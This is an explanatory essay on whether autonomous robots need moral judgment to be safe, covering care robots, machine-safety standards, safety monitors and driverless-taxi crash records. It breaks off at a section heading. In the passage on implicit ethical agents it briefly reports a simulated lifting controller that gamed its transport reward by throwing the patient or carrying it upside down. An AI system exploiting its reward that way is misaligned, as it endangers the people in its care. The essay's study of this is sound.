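# Whether autonomous robots can be made safe without being moral agents

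## The question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and selects its own actions without real-time human input. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons, and some machines used in hospitals and homes. These robots can hurt people, and engineers try to prevent this with sensors, guards and limits on use, as they do for lifts and lawnmowers. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists in the field of machine ethics have argued that these measures will not be enough, and that robots acting on their own among people will need some capacity for moral judgment. Critics reply that people need robots to be safe, and that talk of moral robots confuses the issue.

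### A robot that lifts patients

Moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair is hard physical work that often injures care staff, and patients who stay in bed too long develop pressure injuries. Japanese engineers have tried for about twenty years to build robots that can do the job. In the press release *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented ROBEAR, an experimental robot that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. According to *CART-MPC* (2025), safety concerns and large size have kept ROBEAR and similar robots out of real care settings.

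More recently, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot, AIREC, that carried a medical mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair with no human intervention during the transfer. The team believe no humanoid had done this before. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and some attempts failed. The team name two obstacles to lifting a real person. The first is that holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, and AIREC's motors supply 220. The second is that nobody can yet certify that a small change in circumstances will not lead the robot's neural-network controller to make a dangerous movement.

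*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) sets unusually specific conditions for such a robot to be safe, though it is a company's draft and has no standing as a standard. The robot must respond within 200 milliseconds when the forces on the patient differ from the plan by more than 15%, and must stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons. If the patient tips more than 8 degrees off the planned path, it must begin to support them within 150 milliseconds. It must pause within half a second of a cry or another sign of distress, and must set the patient down within 50 millimetres of the target. It must also obtain a signal of consent before it starts and again at each phase of the lift. If the signal is missing or unclear, it must halt and call for a person. A robot that fails any one of these requirements fails overall.

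Designers can fix every one of these responses in advance, and none requires the robot to work out whether it would be right to lift this patient now. Setting a limit of 50 newtons still requires a moral judgment about how much risk a patient may bear, but the people who write the limit make that judgment and the robot only applies the result. For the patient's dignity, Eide and Holt instead rely on a human supervisor at every transfer, because they suppose, as a worked example, that trained evaluators cannot agree reliably on how to score it. The two sides dispute whether people can always make the moral judgments in this way or whether some robots will have to make some of them.

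### Autonomy

The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, which a draft of the vocabulary ties to the quality of the machine's decisions and to its independence. A robot can work without human intervention while hardly choosing its movements by what it senses, as AIREC did in the transfer. The team had the physical robot replay movements that its controller had produced in simulation, where the controller did choose movements by what it sensed and adjusted to bodies of different weights.

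Philosophers usually mean something else by "autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. Kant's moral autonomy is different. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy*, traces it to the idea that morality consists of "self-enacted principles". A lifting robot has no life of its own to direct and sets no principles for itself, so it is autonomous only in the engineer's sense.

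Müller (2020) concludes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility requires autonomy in the strong, philosophical sense, and that a machine can have considerable technical autonomy without raising any question about its own responsibility. An argument that moves from "the robot acted autonomously" to "the robot must answer for what it did" uses "autonomously" in the technical sense but needs the philosophical one to reach its conclusion.

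### Three senses of safety

Under safety standards, something can be safe and still carry some risk. ISO/IEC (1990), a guide for people who write these standards, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *Risk and Safety*, by the sensor maker Keyence, quotes the same guide's definition as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under either wording, somebody has to decide what is acceptable or tolerable. Electropedia's *safety* entry, part of an official vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that standards writers look for the best balance among several factors, including human behaviour.

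The definitions differ more over what counts as harm. The narrowest sense covers bodily injury. A standard definition reproduced by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, covers physical injury or damage to people's health. Nurses in the focus groups for *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, for example, worried that a robot might break the bones of a patient whose muscles resisted the movement. "Safety" without a qualifier means freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury.

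In a wider sense, safety covers harm of any kind. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) includes psychological safety, the avoidance of stress and discomfort, alongside physical safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, consider also counting the theft or misuse of personal data as harm. But they point out that if every device that might cause harm in this wide sense had to reason about ethics, kettles and alarm clocks would have to as well.

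A robot can be the means of wronging someone it has not harmed. Suppose it gently lifts a sleeping patient who has refused to be moved. She may be neither injured nor frightened, but she still has a complaint. Robots may also help protect patients' dignity. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) associated dignity, as well as reduced harm, with robots that help patients into bed, since a machine may spare a patient the feeling of being exposed in front of another person. The claim that a care robot needs moral judgment "to be safe" might therefore be false if "safe" means only that it does not injure patients, but true if it also means that it does not override their refusals.

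### Moor's four kinds of machine

Both sides of the debate borrow a classification from the philosopher James Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. A more awkward example is his imaginary program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works well until 2000 and does damage afterwards, even though the program itself hasn't changed. The word "agent" applies only loosely to the simplest of these machines. Formosa and Ryan observe in *Making Moral Machines* that an ordinary kettle can burn your hand but does not act in any meaningful sense.

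An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right sum and caps daily withdrawals, although nothing in it represents honesty. AIREC's controller is an example from robotics. In simulation, a version that the team had rewarded mainly for bringing the patient nearer the wheelchair sometimes threw the patient through the air, and once carried the patient upside down by the ankles. Miller and colleagues stopped this largely by withholding the reward for transport whenever the robot's arms were too far from the body. The resulting controller contains no principle against throwing people; it was trained so that throwing them no longer earned that reward. The consent check that Eide and Holt propose is near the upper boundary of this class, because consent is plainly a moral matter but the robot would handle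 it as a reflex, by not lifting without a signal. If the robot had to weigh a refusal against the danger of pressure injuries, it would belong to the next class.

That class is the *explicit ethical agent*, a machine that represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do. In Moor's phrase, such machines act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". They hold general principles and interpret them to fit the situation. Formosa and Ryan's example is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises total happiness. They think engineers could build a crude version today, and they leave open whether anyone should. The example is borderline, because a car with the bare instruction to steer towards the emptier lane would do the same thing, though only its designers would have the moral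 reason in mind. Formosa and Ryan accept that the line between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes unclear. A crash test therefore cannot always show which kind of agent a car is, because it measures only behaviour.

Explicit agents also differ in the range of moral situations they can handle. A weapon's software might represent the rules of war but not those of patient confidentiality. Formosa and Ryan therefore distinguish domain-specific explicit agents from general-purpose ones, which could also handle situations they weren't designed for.

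A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (its thoughts are about things) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether a general-purpose explicit agent that handled every moral situation as well as a person, but had no inner life, would lack anything that moral agency requires. Moor advises them to concentrate on explicit agents rather than full ones.

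### Agents, patients and who answers for harm

A moral agent is something that makes moral judgments and acts on them. Three other ideas are often associated with moral agency, but each can apply to something that is not a moral agent.

Moral responsibility is being a proper target of praise or blame. Moor would hold an explicit robot responsible only in the causal sense, meaning that it produced the harm and people should therefore repair or reprogram it. Legal liability is being required to pay or face a penalty, and the law can assign it to whoever is convenient. Corporations are legal persons although they are not conscious, and an owner can be liable for a dog that was out of her control. Moral patiency is being owed moral consideration for one's own sake. Müller gives simple animals as an example of patients that are not agents, because they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices.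 Philosophers normally assume that every agent is also a patient. An explicit robot without consciousness would challenge that assumption, since it would make moral judgments but have no welfare to harm.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of a therapy dog in a care home shows how little these ideas depend on one another. The dog works among frail people it could hurt, and its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Yet cruelty to the dog would be wrong, and if it bites a resident, some person will have to answer for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the dog to distinguish being in a morally charged situation from being delegated a moral role, which means being given a moral question to decide. A lifting robot is in a morally charged situation, but it has a moral role only if somebody leaves a moral question for it to decide.

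### Two meanings of "artificial moral agent"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use "artificial moral agent" (AMA) for robots that reason morally without real-time human input, where the reasoning aims at "going beyond safety and security decisions". In their reply, Formosa and Ryan quote that definition and then reserve the term for Moor's explicit and full ethical agents. Müller notes a stronger usage, in which an AMA has rights and responsibilities, and suspects that no machine currently fits it.

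Comparing these usages resolves several disagreements. Moor would call a lifting robot with force limits and a reliable stop an implicit ethical agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call it a safe robot and drop the moral vocabulary, which they think misleads the public into believing that the machine cares. They and Moor need not disagree about any fact concerning the robot. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to work reliably and safely, and add that no one objects to building safe machines. Someone who says that AMAs are impossible because machines are not conscious and someone who says that a simple one is already within reach may also both be right, if the first means full agents and the second means explicit ones.

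Some disagreement remains after accounting for the difference in terms. Formosa and Ryan hold that certain robots will have to weigh one person's safety against another's, or safety against a patient's own choice, when they cannot sensibly refer the decision to a human. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no good reason to give machines that role. Their definition of an artificial moral agent (AMA) also does not settle whether choosing between two people's safety goes "beyond" a safety decision. If such a choice does not, the car that counts pedestrians is an explicit agent by Moor's definition but not an AMA by theirs. Formosa and Ryan's usage avoids this problem because it depends on how the machine decides, not on what the decision is about. On that usage, an AMA is an explicit or full ethical agent.

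### Where the debate came from

The idea of building ethics into robots reached the public through fiction. Isaac Asimov's stories, collected in *I, Robot* in 1950, gave robots three laws. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders unless obeying would break the first law; and it must preserve itself unless doing so would break either of the others. Engineers could not use these laws as a specification, because they do not define harm, set an acceptable level of risk, or give guidance when every option carries some danger. Moor notes that a robot following the first law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. A hospital robot could neither lift a patient, who might fall, nor leave her in place, where she might develop pressure injuries.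 Asimov knew the laws had these problems and based his plots on conflicts between them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins trace the term "machine ethics" to Mitchell Waldrop's 1987 *AI Magazine* article "A Question of Responsibility". Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and that people should think about those values openly. The subject later became a research field, with a 2005 symposium held by the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, and a 2011 collection edited by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how to build artificial moral agents. They compared programming in a moral theory with letting a machine learn from many particular cases, and favoured a mixture. Moor wrote in the same year that to aim only at implicit ethical agents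 was "to be content with too little". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote against the ambition to go further.

### Three questions in one

Whether autonomous robots can be made safe without being moral agents involves three questions. The first is whether moral agency is necessary for safety. To show that it is, someone would have to identify a robot whose risk of injuring people stays unacceptable under every feasible combination of design, restriction and supervision, but would become acceptable if the robot could make moral judgments. The second is whether moral agency is sufficient for safety. It is not sufficient by itself, because AIREC's shoulders would be too weak to lift a 50 kg adult however well the robot reasoned. It is harder to say whether a robot with the strength and skill to do the job would become safer or more dangerous if it also acted on its own moral conclusions. The third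 is whether safety is all that people should want from a robot, since it could pass every injury test and still lift a patient who had said no. A person could consistently hold that moral agency is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety and still want some of it in a care robot.

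## What safety engineering can secure in an autonomous robot

To make robots safe, engineers use the same method that made dangerous machines acceptably safe long before any machine chose its own movements. They work out what could hurt someone, how badly and how often, and then change the machine, its surroundings or its instructions until the remaining risk is acceptable. If that method can deal with every serious danger a robot poses, the robot does not need moral judgment to be safe.

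### From hazards to protective measures

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, a design team first determines what the machine is for, who will come near it and how people might misuse it. The team then lists the machine's hazards, meaning anything about it that could cause harm. For robots outside factories, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft circulated for comment, gives designers a starting list that covers batteries, extreme temperatures, collisions, loss of balance while carrying a load, mental stress, people's awareness of the robot, and "autonomous decisions and actions". Designers deal with a bad choice by the robot under that last heading, following the same steps as for a dangerous shape or a noisy motor.

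For each hazard, the team estimates how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. The draft adds a third factor, whether the person could avoid the harm. A healthy adult can step back from a slow arm, but a patient lying in the robot's arms cannot. These three factors determine how reliable the robot's protective electronics must be. A related standard, ISO 13849, grades that reliability from a to e. At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour of operation.

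The team then reduces the risk in a fixed order. It removes the hazard by design if it can, adds guards and protective functions for what remains, and warns users about the rest. On a robot that lifts patients, designers can round the edges and cover joints that might catch fingers. They can't design out the main hazard, which is that arms strong enough to hold an adult can also crush one. So they add protective functions, such as the 50-newton limit on unexpected force that Eide and Holt propose. The manual then warns users about the remaining risks, for example by stating the maximum patient weight.

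The order matters because the later measures depend on more things going right. A joint with no gap cannot trap a finger, whatever else happens. A force sensor can fail, and a tired nurse may not read a warning. Even a well-designed robot can become dangerous if its owners neglect it. In September 2026 the American robotics trade association A3 published a standard on what users of mobile factory robots must do in daily operation, as Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports.

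After each round the team checks whether its measures have created new hazards, and repeats the process until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 applies this method to industrial robots. The third edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself and replaced the 2011 edition, while a companion part covers installing the robot in a workplace. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and sorts robots into two classes, with different reliability requirements for their protective functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article by a robot maker, puts the number of required safety functions at more than 20, up from just a few in 2011. The functions in the standard include monitoring the robot's speed, limiting its stopping time and distance, and checking that a stopped robot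 stays still.

The standard deliberately avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" on the grounds that engineers can validate only a particular application as safe for working beside people, not a robot on its own. For example, an arm that is harmless when handing over foam blocks may be lethal when handing over knives.

ISO 10218 covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers service robots, which work in places such as homes, shops and hotels. In June 2026 ISO still listed its second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2024 draft of that edition excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, medical devices and military robots, and sets no requirements for road traffic or transporting people. It therefore doesn't cover driverless taxis or weapons, and probably doesn't cover hospital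 robots that carry patients. Philosophers who argue over moral agency in robots write mostly about these machines. Other rules apply to them, but ISO 13482 is not proof that ordinary standards already cover them.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that the main safety standards were adapting more slowly than humanoid robots were advancing. Most of the studies concentrated on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or the social and ethical side of safety.

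### How far an arm must stay from a person

One protective function is simple enough to work through in full. In speed and separation monitoring, a robot arm measures how far away the nearest person is and stops before the two can meet. The distance it needs is

*S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + m*

Here *v_h* is the speed at which the person approaches and *v_r* is the robot's speed. The reaction time *t_r* is the delay between the sensor detecting the person and the brakes engaging. The stopping time *t_s* is how long the arm then takes to stop, and *d_s* is how far it travels in that time. The margin *m* allows for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches out ahead of the body.

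Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. During those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it begins to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the total is 1.3 metres, and the arm must already be slowing down if the person is any closer.

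A slower arm needs less room. If it always brakes at the same rate, halving its speed to 0.5 metres per second halves the stopping time to 0.2 seconds and cuts the braking distance to 0.05 metres. The required separation falls to 0.78 metres. For any robot speed *v*, with the other figures unchanged, the formula becomes

*S = 0.36 + 0.74v + 0.2v²*

so the robot can also work backwards from the distance it measures to the highest speed it may use. Real arms do not brake quite so evenly, and ISO 10218 therefore includes a procedure for measuring stopping times and distances.

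The calculation uses no moral concepts. The arm does not need to represent the value of a life, or even that the thing approaching is a person. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent. People made the moral judgments when they chose the inputs. A wider margin protects workers better but slows production, so whoever sets it weighs workers' safety against output. The approach speed of 1.6 metres per second is based on an assumption about who will be nearby. The same arm would need 2.0 metres of separation from a child running at 3 metres per second. The new ISO 13482 warns designers to consider whether the standard data on approach speeds suit the robot's users, especially children and the elderly.

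A robot that lifts patients must touch them, so it cannot protect them by keeping its distance. For robots that touch people, ISO 10218 provides for power and force limiting, which keeps contact tolerable. Force limits for factory workers draw on studies of how much pressure causes pain on different parts of the body. A frail patient with thin skin and brittle bones would need lower limits, but the robot must still apply enough force to hold her up.

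### Monitors that overrule the main controller

The distance formula works only if something in the robot enforces it, and the robot's main controller may be too complicated to certify, as AIREC's neural network is. Engineers can leave the complicated controller unverified and add a simple one that can overrule it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

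In such a design, the complex controller proposes each movement. Many times a second, a monitor compares the robot's distance from the nearest person with the distance required at the proposed speed. The complex controller stays in charge while there is enough room; otherwise, the monitor hands control to a simple program that can only brake.

The monitor has to hand control to the simple program while braking can still work. Engineers therefore try to prove that whenever the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge, the simple program could still stop the robot in time. The proof depends on the brakes, the sensor delay and the assumed speed of the person, not on the neural network. Even if the network proposed absurd movements, the arm would stop before hitting anyone. This strongly supports the view that safety does not require moral agency, because a few lines of verified code can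 contain a controller that nobody understands, provided that the proof's assumptions are true.

The same arrangement is harder to build for a robot that is holding someone. If the monitor overrides AIREC's controller mid-lift and stops the robot, the patient is left hanging in the air. To avoid this, the simple program would have to be able to lower a patient of any build from any point in the lift, so it would no longer be very simple.

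### Changing the world to suit the robot

Engineers can also make a robot safer by restricting where it works. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this *envelopment*, after "envelope", the engineers' term for the space a robot can reach. His best-known example is the dishwasher. It doesn't have to tell a wine glass from a saucepan, as a robot standing at a sink would, because it encloses a small space where spraying hot water at everything works well. In *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020), Scott Robbins, van Wynsberghe's co-author, extended the idea to machines that learn. He argued that people need to know the boundaries within which such a machine will work, the inputs it will receive and the outputs it can produce, even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

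A fence around a factory robot and a rule that keeps the public out are both envelopes, meaning limits on the conditions in which the robot operates. Standards use envelopes too. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a planned standard for robots that have to balance, excludes from its scope hazards from extreme climates, climbing vertical surfaces and carrying molten metal. A driverless car's envelope is called its operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which it may drive itself. A car that can do all the driving within its domain, without a human driver, is at Level 4 on the industry's scale. A Level 5 car would need no envelope, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no Level 5 car exists.

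Envelopment can remove moral problems along with physical dangers. A hospital trolley that runs in its own locked corridor will never have to choose whom to let past. But this disadvantages other people, who can no longer use the corridor. A city cannot fence off its streets, and a care home organised around the needs of a robot might be a worse place to live. An envelope in a public place is also incomplete, since a company that keeps its cars off the motorway still can't prevent people from stepping out between parked vans.

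### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best available test of these methods in a public place, because they have carried passengers through ordinary traffic for long enough to allow comparisons with human drivers. Among their operators, Waymo has by far the most published data. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the company reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

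Waymo's own researchers produced the largest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks they built from police crash reports and state mileage figures. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by the same group, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

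In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released an outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The IIHS is a research body funded by American motor insurers, which have their own interest in knowing who crashes. The paper compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. It excludes motorways because the taxis did not use them. The paper has been submitted to a journal but is still a preprint, and it relies on Waymo for the mileage.

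The crashes were hard to count fairly because companies in those years had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers failed to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident the companies had filed and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they kept 159, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these.

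| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
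| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

According to the ratios in this table, all from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury result is fairly robust, because even if all seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity had injured somebody, the rate would still have been about 72% below the human one.

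Other results are much weaker. The interval for being hit from behind just includes 1, so the apparent reduction could be chance. Three cyclist crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers around bicycles. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, but it counts a narrower class of crash. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is also weak evidence, because at the human rate there would have been only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and having none would be unsurprising even for an average driver.

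Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that estimate rested on two crashes. Part of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco may come from how human crashes are reported. The threshold for reporting damage was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. Drivers in San Francisco had about half as many police-reported crashes per mile as drivers in Phoenix, but on Waymo's own benchmarks they have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile. Police in San Francisco probably record a smaller share of minor crashes, which would make Waymo look worse by comparison.

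Other features of the comparison favour Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drivers who were drunk, distracted or aggressive, and a sober, attentive driver would do better than that average. Insurance records, which avoid some of the problems with police reports, also show fewer injury claims for Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

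Together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where the cars have driven. This result can't be extended to other companies, because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues also warn that outperforming human drivers is not enough to make a car "safe", which is right if safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. People accept a good deal of danger from one another on the roads and may reasonably demand more safety from a company's fleet.

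Crash counts measure only behaviour, so they do not prove that safe driving needs no moral reasoning. But the biggest improvements were in avoiding crashes such as hitting the car in front or running off the road with no other vehicle involved. Avoiding these takes attention and a sensible following distance, neither of which requires a moral theory. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff, who may account for some of the improvement.

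Crash statistics omit some dangers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists Waymo cars that parked in cycle lanes, drove past school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. If a taxi delays a fire engine, no one will record any harm caused by the delay as a crash involving the taxi.

### Hazards that nobody specified

A monitor protects people only from hazards that someone thought to specify and that the sensors can detect. In March 2018, an Uber test car whose human operator was not watching the road killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and kept changing its classification of her, so it never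 predicted her path correctly.

Waymo's recalls follow a milder version of the same pattern. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Sensors have trouble detecting a chain across a driveway, which a person would easily understand. In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. In 2026 the Safety Board opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

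Recalls are evidence both for and against safety engineering. Once engineers have identified a hazard, they can correct every car in the fleet with one software update, whereas each new human driver has to learn about school buses from scratch. But the engineers may learn of the hazard only after the cars have encountered it. The method therefore works best where the same situations recur and early mistakes do little damage. It works less well for robots with learned controllers in open settings, where the possible hazards may be endless.

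Moral judgment probably would not have helped in these cases. Uber's car failed to predict that a person was about to be in its path, and a car with excellent moral principles but the same prediction software would have hit Herzberg too. A better argument for giving robots moral judgment would use cases in which the robot perceives the situation correctly but its safety rules still give it no acceptable instruction.

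### When the safe state is dangerous

Every monitor needs a safe fallback. For a factory arm, this is usually standing still. For a car, it is usually pulling over and stopping, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

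Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 it released the firm's report, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to get out of the traffic. The software had no record of a person under the car, although one of the car's cameras had her legs in view. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without finding out what.

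The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact, which is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. In this case the rule caused harm because the software had misclassified the collision. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

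The human driver in Exponent's comparison stops because she may have hurt someone. Designers can make a car similarly cautious without giving it moral sense, by having it stay where it is after any impact it cannot identify. That rule would have kept the car from dragging the woman. It would also leave some cars stopped in fast traffic after hitting a plastic bag, so the designers would have to decide how many extra collisions to accept. When staying and moving would each endanger someone, the designers are choosing whom to put at risk, even if the car only follows their rule.

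Walking robots pose a related problem, because cutting the power makes most factory machines safer but makes a humanoid on two legs fall over. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a Korean news report from February 2026, quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, on an ISO project in which more than 120 experts from 17 countries are drafting a safety standard. It will cover robots of any shape that fall when they lose power, and the experts hope to publish it around May 2028. Until then, the makers of these robots have to decide for themselves what an emergency stop should do.

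A lifting robot would need brakes that lock its arms when the power fails, so that it does not drop the patient. Locked arms can also trap someone, which is why ISO 10218 has requirements for moving a robot's joints without power. A nurse may then have to free the patient by hand, so locking the arms is safe only if a nurse who knows how to do this is nearby.

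## The argument that a safe robot is enough

In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons that machine ethicists had published for building artificial moral agents. One of the main reasons was that robots without moral judgment will hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that engineers already know how to make machines safe without teaching them ethics.

### The argument and its missing premise

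Set out as numbered premises, their argument runs as follows.

1. People have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or by limiting where the machines may work.
2. A machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, meaning a moral question that it must decide.
3. Preventing a machine from harming people is a matter of safety, and morality covers much more than safety.
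4. Therefore, the wish to prevent harm gives nobody a reason to build AMAs.

The premise about dangerous machines is based on past machines. Lawnmowers have guards, ovens have lights that warn of a hot hob, and people do not use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that machine ethicists were the first to propose moral reasoning as a way to make a dangerous machine safe. That is a reason to be suspicious of the proposal, but lawnmowers and ovens do not choose their own actions around people, so we cannot conclude from them that the old remedies will always work.

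The premise about safety also leaves a gap, because moral reasoning could be the best way to achieve safety even if safety is the only goal. A hospital, for example, might teach its staff ethics partly because nurses who respect their patients injure fewer of them.

The argument also needs the premise that, for any autonomous robot worth using, people can settle the moral questions themselves, beforehand or while supervising, and still make the robot acceptably safe. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not state this premise. They think that people who want artificial moral agents have to show why anyone needs them.

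### Lift doors, therapy dogs and emergency calls

A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people. The door needs only one response, reopening, because that is almost always harmless. People on other floors wait a few seconds longer, and the designers decided that this matters less than a crushed arm. The example supports the argument that a safe robot is enough, but only for machines with a harmless fallback. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman while pulling over did not have one, and a robot holding a patient in mid-air may not have one either.

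The therapy dog is more like a robot because it chooses its own movements. But a care home does not leave the dog in charge of anyone. If a resident falls or wants to be left alone, a person responds. So the example shows that something without moral judgment can be safe among vulnerable people when somebody with moral judgment is nearby.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, replies that a dog able to understand the residents' values would give them a better experience. He may be right, but this is a reason to want better care and does not show that the present dog is unsafe.

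The third example is Corti, a program that analyses the caller's speech and breathing during emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest (van Wynsberghe and Robbins write "heart attack"). The human call handler receives Corti's estimate and decides what to do. The situation is morally charged because lives depend on these calls, but the call handler keeps the moral role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins compare Corti to the monitors in an operating theatre.

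The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, objects that Corti is not autonomous, because it cannot get help to anyone without a human operator. It is therefore not the kind of machine the debate is about. A fairer test would be a system that ran an emergency service without human call handlers, and Fossa thinks such a system would be an AMA.

Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, disagrees with Fossa about this. He imagines a future Corti that judges the facts as reliably as a person and sends ambulances by itself. In his view it would still need only a few fixed rules, like a cash machine, because it would make one kind of decision in one kind of situation. If two calls came in and only one ambulance was free, it would need a rule for choosing between them, but a health authority could write that rule in advance. Fossa is right that the existing Corti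 proves little about autonomous robots. Rosas's version is better evidence for van Wynsberghe and Robbins, because it would act alone on matters of life and death while people still made the moral judgments.

### Whether any decision can become a moral one

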